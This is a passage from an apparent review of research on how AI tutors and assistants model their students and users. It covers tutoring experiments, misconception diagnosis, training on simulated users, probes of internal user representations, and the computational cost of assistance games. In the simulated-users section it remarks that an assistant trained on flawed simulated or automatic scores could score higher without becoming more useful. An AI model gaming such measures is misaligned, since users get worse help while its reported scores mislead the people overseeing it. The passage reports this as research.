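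A tutor with the wrong student model taught worse than one with no model. The tutor that planned for continuous students failed to teach 96% of memoryless ones within the 120 actions allowed, compared with 50% for the random tutor. It overestimated how much they had learned. Once another example no longer seemed useful, it chose the quickest action, a quiz, and kept quizzing students who needed more examples. Brückner and Nioche doubt that people are memoryless, since most participants in the original study learned. But a tutor that overestimates how much a real student has learned could make the same mistake.

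Human teachers seem to guard against a wrong model of the student by asking more questions. In *Ask or Tell*, people taught a student to build a tower of coloured blocks and had to balance questions against instructions. They favoured questions more than an algorithm optimised for the same task did, even when asking cost them money. The extra questions are a sensible precaution if the teacher's model of the student may be wrong, though they look wasteful if it is right. Losey and O'Malley propose that a robot include the way a person learns in the hidden state it plans over, so that it chooses some actions to find out what kind of learner she is.

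Outside the laboratory, the hidden state is much larger. *Improving Artificial Teachers by Considering How People Learn and Forget* (2021) tracks the probability that a student still remembers each item, and measures success only by what she remembers at the end. It splits the tutor into a "psychologist", which estimates her memory, and a "planner", which chooses what to show. Even 100 skills, each either learned or not, give about 10³⁰ possible states (*RAPID*, 2012). Planners for real courses therefore have to simplify.

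### Explaining a student's own error

Language models offer a simpler way to personalise teaching. They can explain the mistake in a wrong answer without a prepared list of errors. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested whether such explanations help. They recruited 400 adults who had failed to write an equation for a fence along a river, and gave them three practice problems about other fences. One had a gate, one had internal dividers and one used materials with different prices.

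After each attempt, one group saw only the correct answer. A second group also saw a generic explanation and a diagram. The third group saw the same material as the second, plus two or three sentences from a language model about their error when they made a mistake. The fourth group chatted with a Socratic tutor, a language model that withheld the answer and asked guiding questions until they solved the problem or ran out of turns. Everyone then took a test without help. Its three main questions were harder versions of the practice problems.

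| Feedback | Average score on the three main questions | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 6.8 |
| Generic explanation | 48% | 6.8 |
| Generic and personalised explanation | 42% | 7.3 |
| Socratic tutoring | 54% | 13.3 |

People who read about their own errors scored 6 percentage points lower than those who had only the generic explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The plausible range runs from about 16 points worse to 4 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one remains possible. Participants made about two mistakes each, so they read only about two personalised explanations, which may have been too few to have much effect. Asher and colleagues also suggest that these explanations may have been redundant, because they were added to a generic explanation instead of replacing it.

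The Socratic tutoring group scored 9 points, or 0.24 standard deviations, above the average of the two explanation groups (p = 0.048), although the researchers had predicted that it would not do better. The group had no advantage on two further questions that went beyond the practised skills. Participants found Socratic tutoring less frustrating than reading explanations, despite spending almost twice as long on it.

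In one conversation, such a tutor uncovered a misunderstanding. A participant had to fence a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate in one side, and answered x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate, which the participant got right, and then how the gate would change it. The participant's reply revealed that they had removed the whole side containing the gate. The tutor asked whether the gate took up all of that side, and the participant corrected the equation to 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

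The first answer alone did not reveal why the side was missing. Still, the result can't be credited to the tutor's model of each student, because the Socratic group also had more practice, had to try again after every mistake and worked through smaller steps. Asher and colleagues note that developers could write such steps in advance for common errors, which would require much less of a student model.

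### Diagnosing misconceptions

A personalised explanation can help only if the diagnosis behind it is right. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, tested language models on 922 real conversations from an online maths platform. Human tutors had labelled each conversation with the misconception they thought the student had. Most of the 546 different labels occurred only once, and the test used labels that had not appeared in training.

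Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model from 2025, did poorly when it had to choose from all the labels at once, and simple keyword matching put the right label first more often. A three-step method worked better. A language model describes the likely misconception, a search finds the labels with the most similar wording, and a language model ranks them again. With this method, the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B performed about as well as Claude, and further training on tutors' labels generally improved it.

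However, a diagnosis can be worded much like the tutor's and still be seriously wrong. In one case, the system concluded that a student mistook a line's gradient for its horizontal change. The tutor had recorded that she confused the gradient with the point where the line crosses the vertical axis, which calls for a different lesson.

In another conversation, the student had chosen 14 as the value of 7². She typed only "help", "49" and "ok". The tutor labelled her error as confusing squaring with doubling, while the model labelled it as multiplying the base by the exponent. Both explain the 14. Asking for 7³ could help separate them, since multiplying by the exponent would give 21. A planning tutor would ask this kind of question, which a system that only reads finished conversations can't do.

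The test was also easier than real tutoring in that the system never had to recognise a careless slip or a guess. Mitton and colleagues kept only conversations in which the tutor rated the misconception as at least 75% likely. They cite a 2024 study by Ross and Andreas, in which language models adapted their teaching to students' misconceptions better than simple baselines, but worse than methods with an explicit model of misconceptions. Ross and Andreas later improved diagnosis by generating examples of realistic faulty reasoning.

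### Learning to make a student's mistakes

A tutor can also diagnose a misconception by predicting what a student with each possible misconception would write. These predictions supply the likelihoods in Bayes' rule, which the tutor can use to infer the misconception from the student's answer. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to reproduce algebra errors, such as turning 3(x + 2) = 12 into 3x + 2 = 12 by multiplying only the first term in the brackets.

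When the researchers trained a model on a single misconception, to imitate one student, it also made mistakes on types of problem where that misconception did not apply. The better it reproduced the error, the fewer of these other problems it solved correctly. Adding correct solutions to the training data largely fixed this, and one correct example for every four with the error could be enough.

Models trained as tutors learned ten misconceptions together and did not have this problem. Their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%. Liu and colleagues suspect that contrasting several errors helped the models tell right from wrong reasoning. However, with 80 examples per misconception, the models reproduced only one of the ten reliably. Performance kept improving with 100 to 800 examples per misconception, far more than one class could provide.

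Both kinds of model also needed the students' working in their training data. When trained on final answers alone, they reproduced the errors less than 30% of the time, however many examples they had. A final answer may not reveal an error. For instance, a student who divides the wrong way round still solves 5x = 5 correctly. Real tests often record only final answers, whereas Liu and colleagues generated all their data, including the working, with a program. Their study tested only whether the models could reproduce errors, so it doesn't show that such a model would diagnose or teach real students better.

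### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Students often give an AI tutor little evidence from which to model them. Asher and colleagues describe Oreopoulos and Low's two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 middle schools. The median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days and used it in 17% of the sessions in which they made errors. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and most were one or two words or a click on a suggested prompt. Even an excellent inference method could extract little about a student from such messages. A tutor that steps in after every error, as the Socratic one did, gets more evidence, but it then differs from the tutor it is compared with in more than its student model.

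Most trials also test a whole product. In the Khanmigo trial, test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, roughly what Khan Academy's exercises achieve without generative AI. In another experiment cited by Asher and colleagues, high school students who used a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints learned no more than classmates with a textbook and notes. Such results could mean that the tutor's estimate of what students knew was wrong, that the estimate was right but the teaching was poor, or that students ignored the tutor.

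A more informative trial would give two groups the same Socratic tutor for the same length of time, but give the tutor access to students' earlier answers in only one group. Any difference in test scores would then come from that access. A third group could spend the same time on extra practice problems with standard feedback, to show whether conversation with the tutor raises scores more than practice does.

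## Do language models gain from representing experts, novices and users?

The student models in AI tutors usually start from a list of skills or misconceptions that a person wrote. A language model has no such list and learns from text by millions of people, some of them experts and many not. It may form a user model inside its neural network because that helps it predict what people write next. In small, controlled experiments, networks that tell experts from novices need far fewer expert examples. Two studies of assistants that talk to people found that training on simulated users improved results with real users, but neither shows that a better user model caused the improvement.

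### An expert takes over from a novice

In *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on paths across a 20 by 20 grid. Reaching the goal earned 100 points. Each ordinary square subtracted 1 point, and each square in a danger zone subtracted 20. An expert took the best route. A novice headed for the goal without knowing about the danger zones, and an expert took over once the novice had spent two moves in a row inside a zone. Each transformer learned one map from 100,000 paths, given only as sequences of positions and moves.

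The researchers first compared transformers trained only on expert paths with transformers trained only on novice paths that an expert corrected where necessary. Both did well on trips where the direct route was safe. When the direct route crossed a danger zone, the expert-trained transformers generally went around it, while the others reached the goal but did not learn to avoid the zone. On trips that started inside a zone, the expert-trained transformers failed to produce valid routes out, because experts never went there. Those trained on corrections often found a valid route and sometimes the best one.

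### Marking who is acting

Yu and colleagues then inserted a marker into each path to show whether a novice or an expert was acting. When an expert took over, an expert marker came before the rest of the path. The markers had no meaning at the start, so the transformers had to learn what each one predicted. In one condition, only 500 of the 100,000 paths came from an expert acting alone. On new trips where the direct route was dangerous, the transformers found the best path this often:

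| Markers in the training data | Prompt includes the expert marker | Prompt has no marker |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost never | Almost never |
| On every path | About 30% | Never |
| On some paths | More often than the expert share of the data | About as often as the expert share of the data |

A network that predicts the next move from unmarked data must average over the people who might be making it. If experts made 0.5% of the paths, the expert's choice at the start of a trip gets a weight of 0.005. Adding the expert marker to the prompt raises this weight to 1, whereas the agent in Peltola and colleagues' mixture model had to infer the corresponding weight, *w*.

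Without markers, success rose only in proportion to the expert share of the data. By that rule, a transformer trained on unmarked data would need at least 30,000 expert paths to match one trained on marked data with 500. The markers therefore greatly improve sample efficiency, but someone has to supply them.

The corrections also helped. When experts supplied 5% of the data or less, performance was worse if Yu and colleagues replaced the corrected paths with uncorrected novice paths. Corrected paths were about 6% longer, but they still helped more after the researchers removed some to equalise the amount of text.

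The transformers trained with a marker on every path failed completely without one, because nothing in their training resembled an unmarked path. Marking only some of the paths removed this failure, but success without a marker rose only to the expert share of the data. If that share is 0.5%, partial marking does very little for a user who doesn't know to ask for an expert.

Yu and colleagues measured the paths the transformers produced but did not look for a representation of expertise inside them. The new trips were also on maps the transformers had already learned. Signs of expertise in ordinary text are less reliable than a marker, and the researchers leave tests on natural language to future work.

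### Better at stories, no better at helping

An assistant also needs to infer what its user knows and wants, usually without being told. Researchers often test this ability with stories. In a typical one, an object is moved while somebody is out of the room, and the model has to work out where that person will look for it. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether four techniques that raise scores on such stories also make a model more useful in conversation.

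Two of the techniques were prompts. One had the model predict what might happen next and reflect on it before replying, and the other had it take the user's perspective. The other two techniques trained the model further on theory-of-mind problems rewritten in the first person, one by imitating answers and the other by reinforcement learning. The researchers applied the techniques to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024, but could not use reinforcement learning on GPT-4o.

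None of the techniques significantly improved results in mathematics, physics, moral reasoning, coding or document editing. On the benchmark that covered the first three, overall accuracy changed by between −1.8 and +0.3 percentage points. The only significant change in a single subject was in physics, where Llama's score fell from 75% to 68% after it learned to imitate answers.

Simulated counselling conversations went slightly better. GPT-4o had the largest overall gain, from 7.37 to 7.58 with either prompt. The results for Llama were mixed. Reinforcement learning lowered its ethics score by 0.35 points on one set of conversations and 0.40 on another. Both forms of training also lowered its safety score by about 0.1 on one set but not the other. GPT-4o had no significant losses in safety or ethics.

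One hundred people then discussed a personal problem, such as a job crisis, with versions of one of the two models and ranked the replies over three rounds. They had no significant preference among the versions of GPT-4o (p = 0.52) or of Llama (p = 0.94). The participants did not try the models on coding or mathematics, so the evidence on those tasks comes from simulated users.

A good user model could still be useful despite these results. The techniques taught the models to solve puzzles about characters in a story, and a user asking for help with code may pose quite different problems. In one example, a user mentioned taking photos at an art gallery. The unmodified model offered to answer any questions, while the modified ones guessed what the user might want to ask, which helps only if the guess is good.

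### Do newer models use what they infer?

Newer models infer beliefs much better than older ones, but they do not always act on the beliefs they infer. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave six models a scheduling problem with five people and sixteen time slots. Only some of the people learned that an appointment could not move. The model had to say what each person believed about everybody's calendar, then plan five meetings as well as possible given one person's beliefs. In a separate condition, the researchers gave the model the correct beliefs.

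| Model | All of a person's beliefs correct | Best plan, without help | Best plan, with beliefs supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93% | 81% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96% | 89% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3% | 13% | 35% |

Supplying the beliefs in effect gives the model a perfect user model. This helped the smallest model considerably but did not help GPT-6.1 Sol, whose remaining errors therefore came from planning. In a household task where two agents had to find objects and put them away together, supplied beliefs raised Qwen3.5-27B's success from 22 of 40 tasks to 30. The three commercial models already completed at least 92% of the tasks without them. Qwen3.5-4B always correctly predicted where a person would look for an object once it had the correct beliefs, but it completed only 8 of the 40 tasks. The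 people in these tests were fictional, so the study did not directly test helping a real user.

### Practising on simulated users

Another way to give an assistant a user model is to let it practise on users and reward it for good results. Real users are too slow and expensive for thousands of practice conversations, so developers usually have a second language model play the user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used this loop:

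1. A program extracts a goal from a real conversation, such as rewriting a text concisely, and gives it to the simulated user but not to the assistant.
2. The simulated user and the assistant talk for up to five rounds.
3. Two other language models, which can see the goal, score the conversation from 0 to 10.
4. Training makes the assistant's replies more probable if the conversation scored above average for its group, and less probable if it scored below.

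The arrangement resembles an assistance game because only the user knows the goal and the assistant does better by inferring it. But the assistant doesn't have to represent the user explicitly. Anything it learns about people comes from the simulated user, so errors in the simulation are a form of misspecification.

Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. They compared each with the untrained assistant on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real conversations, and tested two of the copies with people. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

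| Simulated user during training | Win rate on WildBench | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| A language model told to play a user | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| The same, with a real person's opening message | 59.9% | Not tested |
| A language model told to play a user with a given personality | 61.3% | Not tested |
| A language model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The 283 participants wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement, and chose between two assistants' replies at every turn. Training with the role-playing model had raised the assistant's score with that simulated user from 69 to 89 out of 100, but it brought no detectable benefit with the participants. Testing the assistant only with the simulated user would therefore have wrongly suggested a large improvement.

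Using a larger fine-tuned model produced a significantly better assistant, raising the win rate on WildBench to 75.0%, but using a larger role-playing model did not. The benefit of realistic users was greatest in creative writing, role-play and editing, and was not significant in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those two subjects depends mainly on solving the problem, which may also explain why Gong and colleagues found no gains there.

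### How simulated users differ from real ones

*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) attributes the unrealistic behaviour of simulated users to the models' training as assistants. A model trained to be a perfect assistant tends to stay cooperative and well organised when it plays a user, whereas real people phrase requests indirectly and are often inconsistent.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulated users brought the same 165 requests to a customer-service agent. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its turns were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. People were more likely to complain when something went wrong. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

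Simulated users are also unreliable judges. GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher ratings for human-likeness than the people who had interacted with it did. The benchmark's automatic score was no better a guide to people's opinions, since people said that 71% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded. An assistant trained on either measure could score higher without becoming more useful.

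It is less clear what makes a simulated user good. On a scale of resemblance to people, the best of the 31 scored 76 out of 100, while one group of people compared with another scored 93. UserLM-8B, the model fine-tuned on real users' messages in *Flipping the Dialogue*, scored 62. Yet Suh and colleagues got their best assistant by training it with a simulated user made in broadly the same way. The tasks may explain the difference. Suh and colleagues' simulated users had a loose writing goal, whereas the simulated customers had to follow detailed instructions. UserLM-8B did this badly and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Neither study included the other's test, so it is unclear whether resemblance to people predicts how much an assistant will learn from a simulated user.

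### Learning which question to ask

Role-played users can still be good practice partners for a narrower skill. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to ask about details that people leave out when they request an image. They define the value of a question as

value = expected result after hearing the answer − expected result without asking

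Suppose someone wants a picture of a family breakfast for a furniture catalogue. The table is equally likely to be oak or pine, and the food is equally likely to be toast or pancakes. If the right table is worth 10 points and the right food 2, guessing earns an average of 5 points for the table and 1 for the food. Asking about the table therefore adds an average of 5 points over guessing, and asking about the food adds 1.

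The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and gave the full version to a simulated user. The assistant's reward was the share of removed details that its final description included. When it could ask one question per missing detail, training raised this share from 28% to 78%. When it could not ask questions, the share stayed at about 14% after training, so the assistant had learned to ask better questions, not to guess better.

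Seventy-six people then tried to recreate a picture by writing a request and answering as many questions as they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and spent 440 seconds instead of 534, even though its questions were longer. The final images were also closer to the originals on a computed measure of similarity. The study did not measure whether participants were happier with the images.

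The simulated users did not stop answering questions the way real people do. They either answered every question or, if impatient, stopped after a random number, regardless of how useful the questions were. Real people gave fewer answers to the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had already conveyed what mattered. Training with impatient simulated users did not help, even in tests with other impatient simulated users.

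The assistant may have learned which details generally matter in a picture without modelling the individual user. The study compared the assistant only with its untrained version, so the results can't show whether it modelled the user.

### Predicting the user's next reply

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest attempt to isolate the user model. Its assistant writes a draft, predicts in words how the user will respond, and revises the draft if it predicts dissatisfaction. The user sees only the final version. During training, a simulated user replies to the drafts, including the discarded ones, and the assistant learns from these replies what it should have predicted.

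The researchers also trained a version with the same instructions, revision steps and reward, but without these corrections to its predictions. The difference between the two is due to learning to predict the user:

| Task | Without training in prediction | With training in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved | 77.8% | 79.6% |
| Code tests passed | 47.0% | 51.1% |
| Overlap with the intended document, out of 100 | 18.0 | 19.1 |

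Each difference is small compared with its margin of error. However, training in prediction also helped on all three tasks without a penalty for long conversations, and the gains in mathematics and coding were larger than with the penalty. With the penalty, users had to write 8% fewer replies in coding and 17% fewer in document writing.

Encouraging the assistant to ask more questions lowered its scores, so the benefit did not come simply from asking more. But the assistant was trained and tested with the same simulated user, and this kind of test gave a misleadingly good result in Suh and colleagues' study. Zeng and colleagues say the most important next step is a trial with people.

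### Can anyone read the user model inside a network?

If a user model exists only as numbers inside a network, people can't inspect it as they could a written list of assumptions. Researchers try to read it with a linear probe, a formula that predicts something about the user, such as her age, from a weighted sum of the network's internal values. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that probes identified users' demographic groups with up to 100% accuracy.

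A probe may identify a user's attributes accurately because the user's words give them away, even if the network has no user model. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, whose probes were 91–98% accurate at identifying users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from conversations with Llama-2. A program that only counted words and letter sequences did equally well. The users in those conversations were role-played, and their wording contained strong clues. The network may still represent its user, but showing this would require conversations in which the wording does not reveal the attribute.

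A stronger test is to change the internal values and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. A survey by Hieu Minh Nguyen in the anthology *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which altering a model's representation of other people's beliefs significantly changed its answers to questions about those beliefs. The questions came from theory-of-mind tests, so the results do not show that the model uses a similar representation to decide how to treat its own user.

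*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) goes further by tracing which neurons lead from a user's remark to an inference about that user. In one example, a user mentions lifting heavy weights at the gym. The researchers have the model fill in a Wikipedia-style fact box about the user, which forces it to state a gender. They call the dataset contrived, and an ordinary conversation has no such box to reveal what the model has inferred.

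A written user model partly avoids these difficulties. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paired a coding agent with a second agent that keeps written notes on each developer's goals and preferences. With simulated developers, the pair solved 59.7% of tasks, compared with 18.1% for the coding agent alone. Letting the coding agent search the raw records of past sessions helped less than the notes did, and with one model it lowered the success rate.

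In a three-week trial, 17 professional developers saw suggestions based on these notes during their own work. They accepted 74% of the suggestions outright and another 12% after changes. The trial had no control group, so it doesn't show that the developers worked faster or better. But they could read each suggestion and reject it before the coding agent acted on it, an option no probe currently gives ordinary users.

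Readable notes may still mislead people about what the network does with them. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examined a recommender that works from written profiles of its users. Editing a profile shifted the network's internal representation smoothly, but the network grouped people by how their profiles were worded, and these groups matched the genres of the items they had reviewed no better than chance. A user who corrected her profile would therefore change how the network represented her, but she couldn't assume that the new representation reflected her taste.

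## What does modelling people cost in computation, and how far has the cost been cut?

To interpret a single answer, an agent that models a person as a planner has to solve that person's planning problem once for every goal they might have, and again for every level of nesting. Exact shortcuts have removed some of this computation, and approximations have removed much more. The largest system so far, the Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues, does most of its computation in training, before anyone uses it.

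### Where the cost comes from

Looking one move ahead takes little computation. If a person has ten possible goals, and she and a robot each have four possible actions, there are 160 combinations of goal, action and response to evaluate (10 × 4 × 4). The one-round method of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac keeps the computation at this scale, but it guarantees the best result only in action-separable games.

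The number of possible question sequences grows quickly as the person looks further ahead. In the word-guessing system of Peltola and colleagues, each answer the person gives affects which word the system asks about next. With K possible words and T steps of foresight, each possible answer leads to K^T sequences of questions, or 100 million for 100 words and four steps.

Peltola and colleagues reduced the number of sequences by averaging the possible next questions. Their system describes each word by a list of numbers. If it would next ask about one word with probability 70% and another with probability 30%, the method replaces both with a single imaginary word whose numbers are 70% of the first word's plus 30% of the second's. This leaves one possible next question instead of 100, so the paths branch only when the person answers "yes" or "no". A plan of T steps has T−1 answers after the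 first, which leaves 2^(T−1) paths. For four steps, that is 8 paths instead of 100 million.

The averaged paths also reduce the computation needed to consider many goals. They depend on how a literal learner would react to her answers, and the learner doesn't know θ, so the agent can compute the eight paths once and store them. To find out what a person with a different θ would prefer, it only has to score the stored paths again with different weights.

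The averaging is exact if the system's next question is certain, but it can mislead otherwise. If the next word is equally likely to be "cat" or "carburettor", the imaginary word lies somewhere between the two, and the system would never ask about it. Even with this approximation, planning three or four steps ahead improved results in simulation. For their main experiments, though, Peltola and colleagues planned only one step ahead, because they did not expect people to predict the system's behaviour for long. A short horizon may therefore make a user model more realistic and reduce the computation it needs.

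### An instruction for every goal

In assistance games, the bottleneck is instead the number of actions. In the POMDP that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived from these games, the number of actions grows much faster than the number of hidden states, which grows only in proportion to the number of goals.

The reduction works as if a coordinator planned for both players without knowing the person's goal. Since the coordinator can't tell her what to do for her actual goal, it has to give her an instruction for each goal she might have. In a kitchen, the instructions might be "if you want soup, add tomatoes; if you want a sandwich, add bread". One complete set of instructions is called a decision rule. A single action in the POMDP consists of a decision rule for the person and an action for the robot, so the number of joint actions is

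|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

Here |A_H| and |A_R| are the numbers of human and robot actions, and |Θ| is the number of possible goals. If the human and robot have four actions each and there are ten recipes, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, decision rules. Combining each rule with the robot's four actions gives about 4.2 million joint actions per move. An eleventh recipe would raise this to 16.8 million.

### Working out her best reply

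Malik and colleagues found that almost all of these joint actions are unnecessary. Their method changes the Bellman update, the standard equation for working backwards from the end of a task to find the value of earlier decisions. In a POMDP, the update applies to conditional plans. A conditional plan for the robot specifies its action now and the plan it will follow after each action the person might take. The standard update is

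value of a plan in state *s* = reward in *s* + γ × sum over next states and observations of (probability × value of the follow-up plan)

As before, γ is the discount factor. The state includes the recipe, and the robot's observation is the person's action. The difficulty is that the probabilities depend on how she will act, and her choice depends on what the robot will do afterwards. Malik and colleagues resolve this circularity as follows:

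1. The algorithm starts with the last move and works backwards. When it reaches an earlier move, it has already stored the value of every possible follow-up plan for every recipe.
2. It picks one candidate plan for the robot. This plan settles what the robot does now and how it will respond to each of her actions, so there is no need to ask what the robot will believe.
3. The person knows the recipe, so the algorithm can look up what each of her actions would be worth to her:

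   Q(*s*, her action) = sum over next states of (probability of the next state × value of the follow-up plan for that action)

4. If she is rational, she takes the action with the highest Q. The update becomes

   value of the plan in *s* = reward in *s* + γ × the highest Q over her actions

The third and fourth steps reduce the computation. Once the robot's plan is fixed, what she would do if she wanted soup doesn't affect the plan's value if she wants a sandwich. The algorithm can therefore find her best action separately for each recipe, which takes 10 × 4, or 40, evaluations for each plan, instead of trying all 1,048,576 combinations. The coordinator no longer chooses her actions, so it plans over only the robot's four actions.

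Suppose a sandwich needs meat and two portions of bread, and soup needs meat and two portions of tomatoes. A person and a robot each add one ingredient, and then the robot adds one more. The robot could plan to add meat and then copy whatever the person added. Under this plan, if she wants a sandwich, adding bread is worth 1 and adding anything else is worth 0, so she adds bread. If she wants soup, she likewise adds tomatoes. The plan is therefore worth 1 for either recipe. The robot could instead plan to add meat and then bread whatever she does, which is worth 1 if she wants a sandwich and 0 if she wants soup. If the robot starts out thinking the two recipes are equally likely, it values the first plan at 1 and the second at 0.5. It uses its belief about the recipe only in this final comparison.

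Malik and colleagues proved that the modified update still finds an optimal plan and cuts the time and memory for each backward step by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|. The update can also be used when the human isn't perfectly rational. Instead of taking the highest Q value, the algorithm then averages the Q values of her actions, weighting each by how likely she is to take that action. If she is Boltzmann-rational with a β of 5, she adds the right ingredient in the example 98% of the time, so the copying plan is worth 0.98. Any other formula that computes her choice probabilities from the Q values also works.

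### From minutes to a fraction of a second

Malik and colleagues measured the speed-up on a kitchen task with two ingredients. Each player could also wait, so each had three actions, and the formula above gives the number of joint actions.

| Recipes | Joint actions in the original reduction | Seconds with the standard update | Seconds with the modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
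| 3 | 81 | 395 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 243 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 |
| 5 | 729 | Ran out of memory | 0.22 |
| 6 | 2,187 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times as fast as the standard method. The standard method used up the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory on any larger problem.

Additional ingredients slowed both methods much more than additional recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. Additional ingredients still slow the modified method because its update reduces the number of joint actions but not the number of plans the robot could follow. Each plan needs a follow-up for every action the person might take. If the robot and the person have four actions each, the robot has 4 one-move plans, 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 two-move plans and 4 × 1,024⁴, or about 4.4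 trillion, three-move plans. The algorithm saves a great deal of computation by discarding plans that could never be the best choice, but exact methods still cannot solve long tasks with many actions.

Malik and colleagues therefore also built the update into two approximate methods. The first, point-based value iteration, finds good plans only for a representative sample of the beliefs the robot might hold. With five ingredients, the standard version found nothing useful in an hour, while the modified version found the best possible plan with five, six and seven. The second, a tree search called POMCP, simulates random continuations of the task instead of listing them all. With six or seven ingredients, only the modified version solved the task within 30,000 simulations. One of the tasks they solved had about 10 billion states.

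The computation still required limited the experiment with people. The researchers had planned to vary the length of the task, but only the tree search could handle longer tasks, and its solutions might have varied in quality. Participants therefore made just two moves per meal.

The method also assumes, unrealistically, that the user knows the robot's whole plan, including what it will do after actions she doesn't take. This makes her best reply easy to calculate, but real users have to guess the plan from experience.

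### How much further can exact methods go?

A mathematical result from July 2026 limits what any shortcut can achieve in general. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple assistance game repeated many times. In each round, the person acts once and the assistant responds, and the person's goal can change between rounds. A pair of strategies specifies the person's action for each goal and the assistant's response to each action. With ten goals, and four actions each for the person and the assistant, there are 4¹⁰ × 4⁴ pairs, or about 268 million.

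The reasoning of Malik and colleagues removes the first factor here too, because the human's best action for each goal is easy to find once the assistant's responses are fixed. The second factor, the number of ways the assistant could respond, is only 256 when the human and the assistant have four actions each, but about 10²⁶ when they have twenty each.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reward, assuming that RP and NP, two classes of computational problem, are different, as most complexity theorists believe. They also gave efficient algorithms that reach this fraction in the long run by using diminishing returns. Each useful link between a person's action and the assistant's response serves some of the person's goals, but a new link adds less when the pair already has more of them.

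The algorithms run separately for the person and the assistant, without a coordinator. The person's algorithm works out good joint strategies and rarely changes them, which gives the assistant time to learn the right responses by trial and error. Learning is slow, since halving the average shortfall from the 63% takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or 4 times as many if the two sides agree on a code beforehand. Real people don't follow such an algorithm. But the 63% limit concerns the hardest games of this kind, and many practical tasks may be easier, as the block-building game is.

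Long lists of goals are also a problem for exact methods. *MindZero* (2026), which tests assistants that help to assemble coloured blocks, points out that a helper has to update its view of the person's goal at every step and come up with plausible goals from scratch. It may work towards the wrong goal if it commits too early, but waiting too long makes it little help.

### A house the assistant cannot see

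Laidlaw and colleagues gave up exact solutions to tackle a much larger task. In their version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint that only she can see, and an assistant builds alongside her in the same 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Each position holds one of ten types of block, counting air. The task has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. It also has over 20,000 actions, although most are impossible at any given moment. The pair gains 1 point for correctly placing or breaking a block and loses 1 point for doing so incorrectly. The researchers took the goals from houses that people had built in Minecraft and kept some of these back for testing.

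The assistant can do some jobs while knowing little about the person's goal. For example, after watching the person outline a foundation, it can dig the foundation without knowing what the roof will look like. But it may not be able to guess the details it needs to add decorations.

To make the problem manageable, Laidlaw and colleagues fixed the model of the person before training the assistant. The assistant adapts to this simulated builder, but the builder's rule for choosing actions never changes in response. This turns the game into an ordinary POMDP with one decision-maker, which is still far too large for the exact methods above.

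### Why the standard algorithm failed

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO learns by trial and error which actions tend to bring reward, without planning ahead. It easily learned to build houses that it could see, but it barely helped when the house was hidden. In these tests, a simulated builder that imitated people worked on 1,000 new houses:

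| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – |
| PPO | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best modified version | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% |

The assistant trained with PPO learned to build little or nothing, which Laidlaw and colleagues attribute to noisy rewards. The pair's points depend on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, so the assistant can't easily tell what it did right. It also has to learn to guess which house the person wants while learning to act on those guesses. Its guesses are poor early in training, and an action that is right 40% of the time loses 0.2 points on average, so the easiest thing to learn is to leave the blocks alone.

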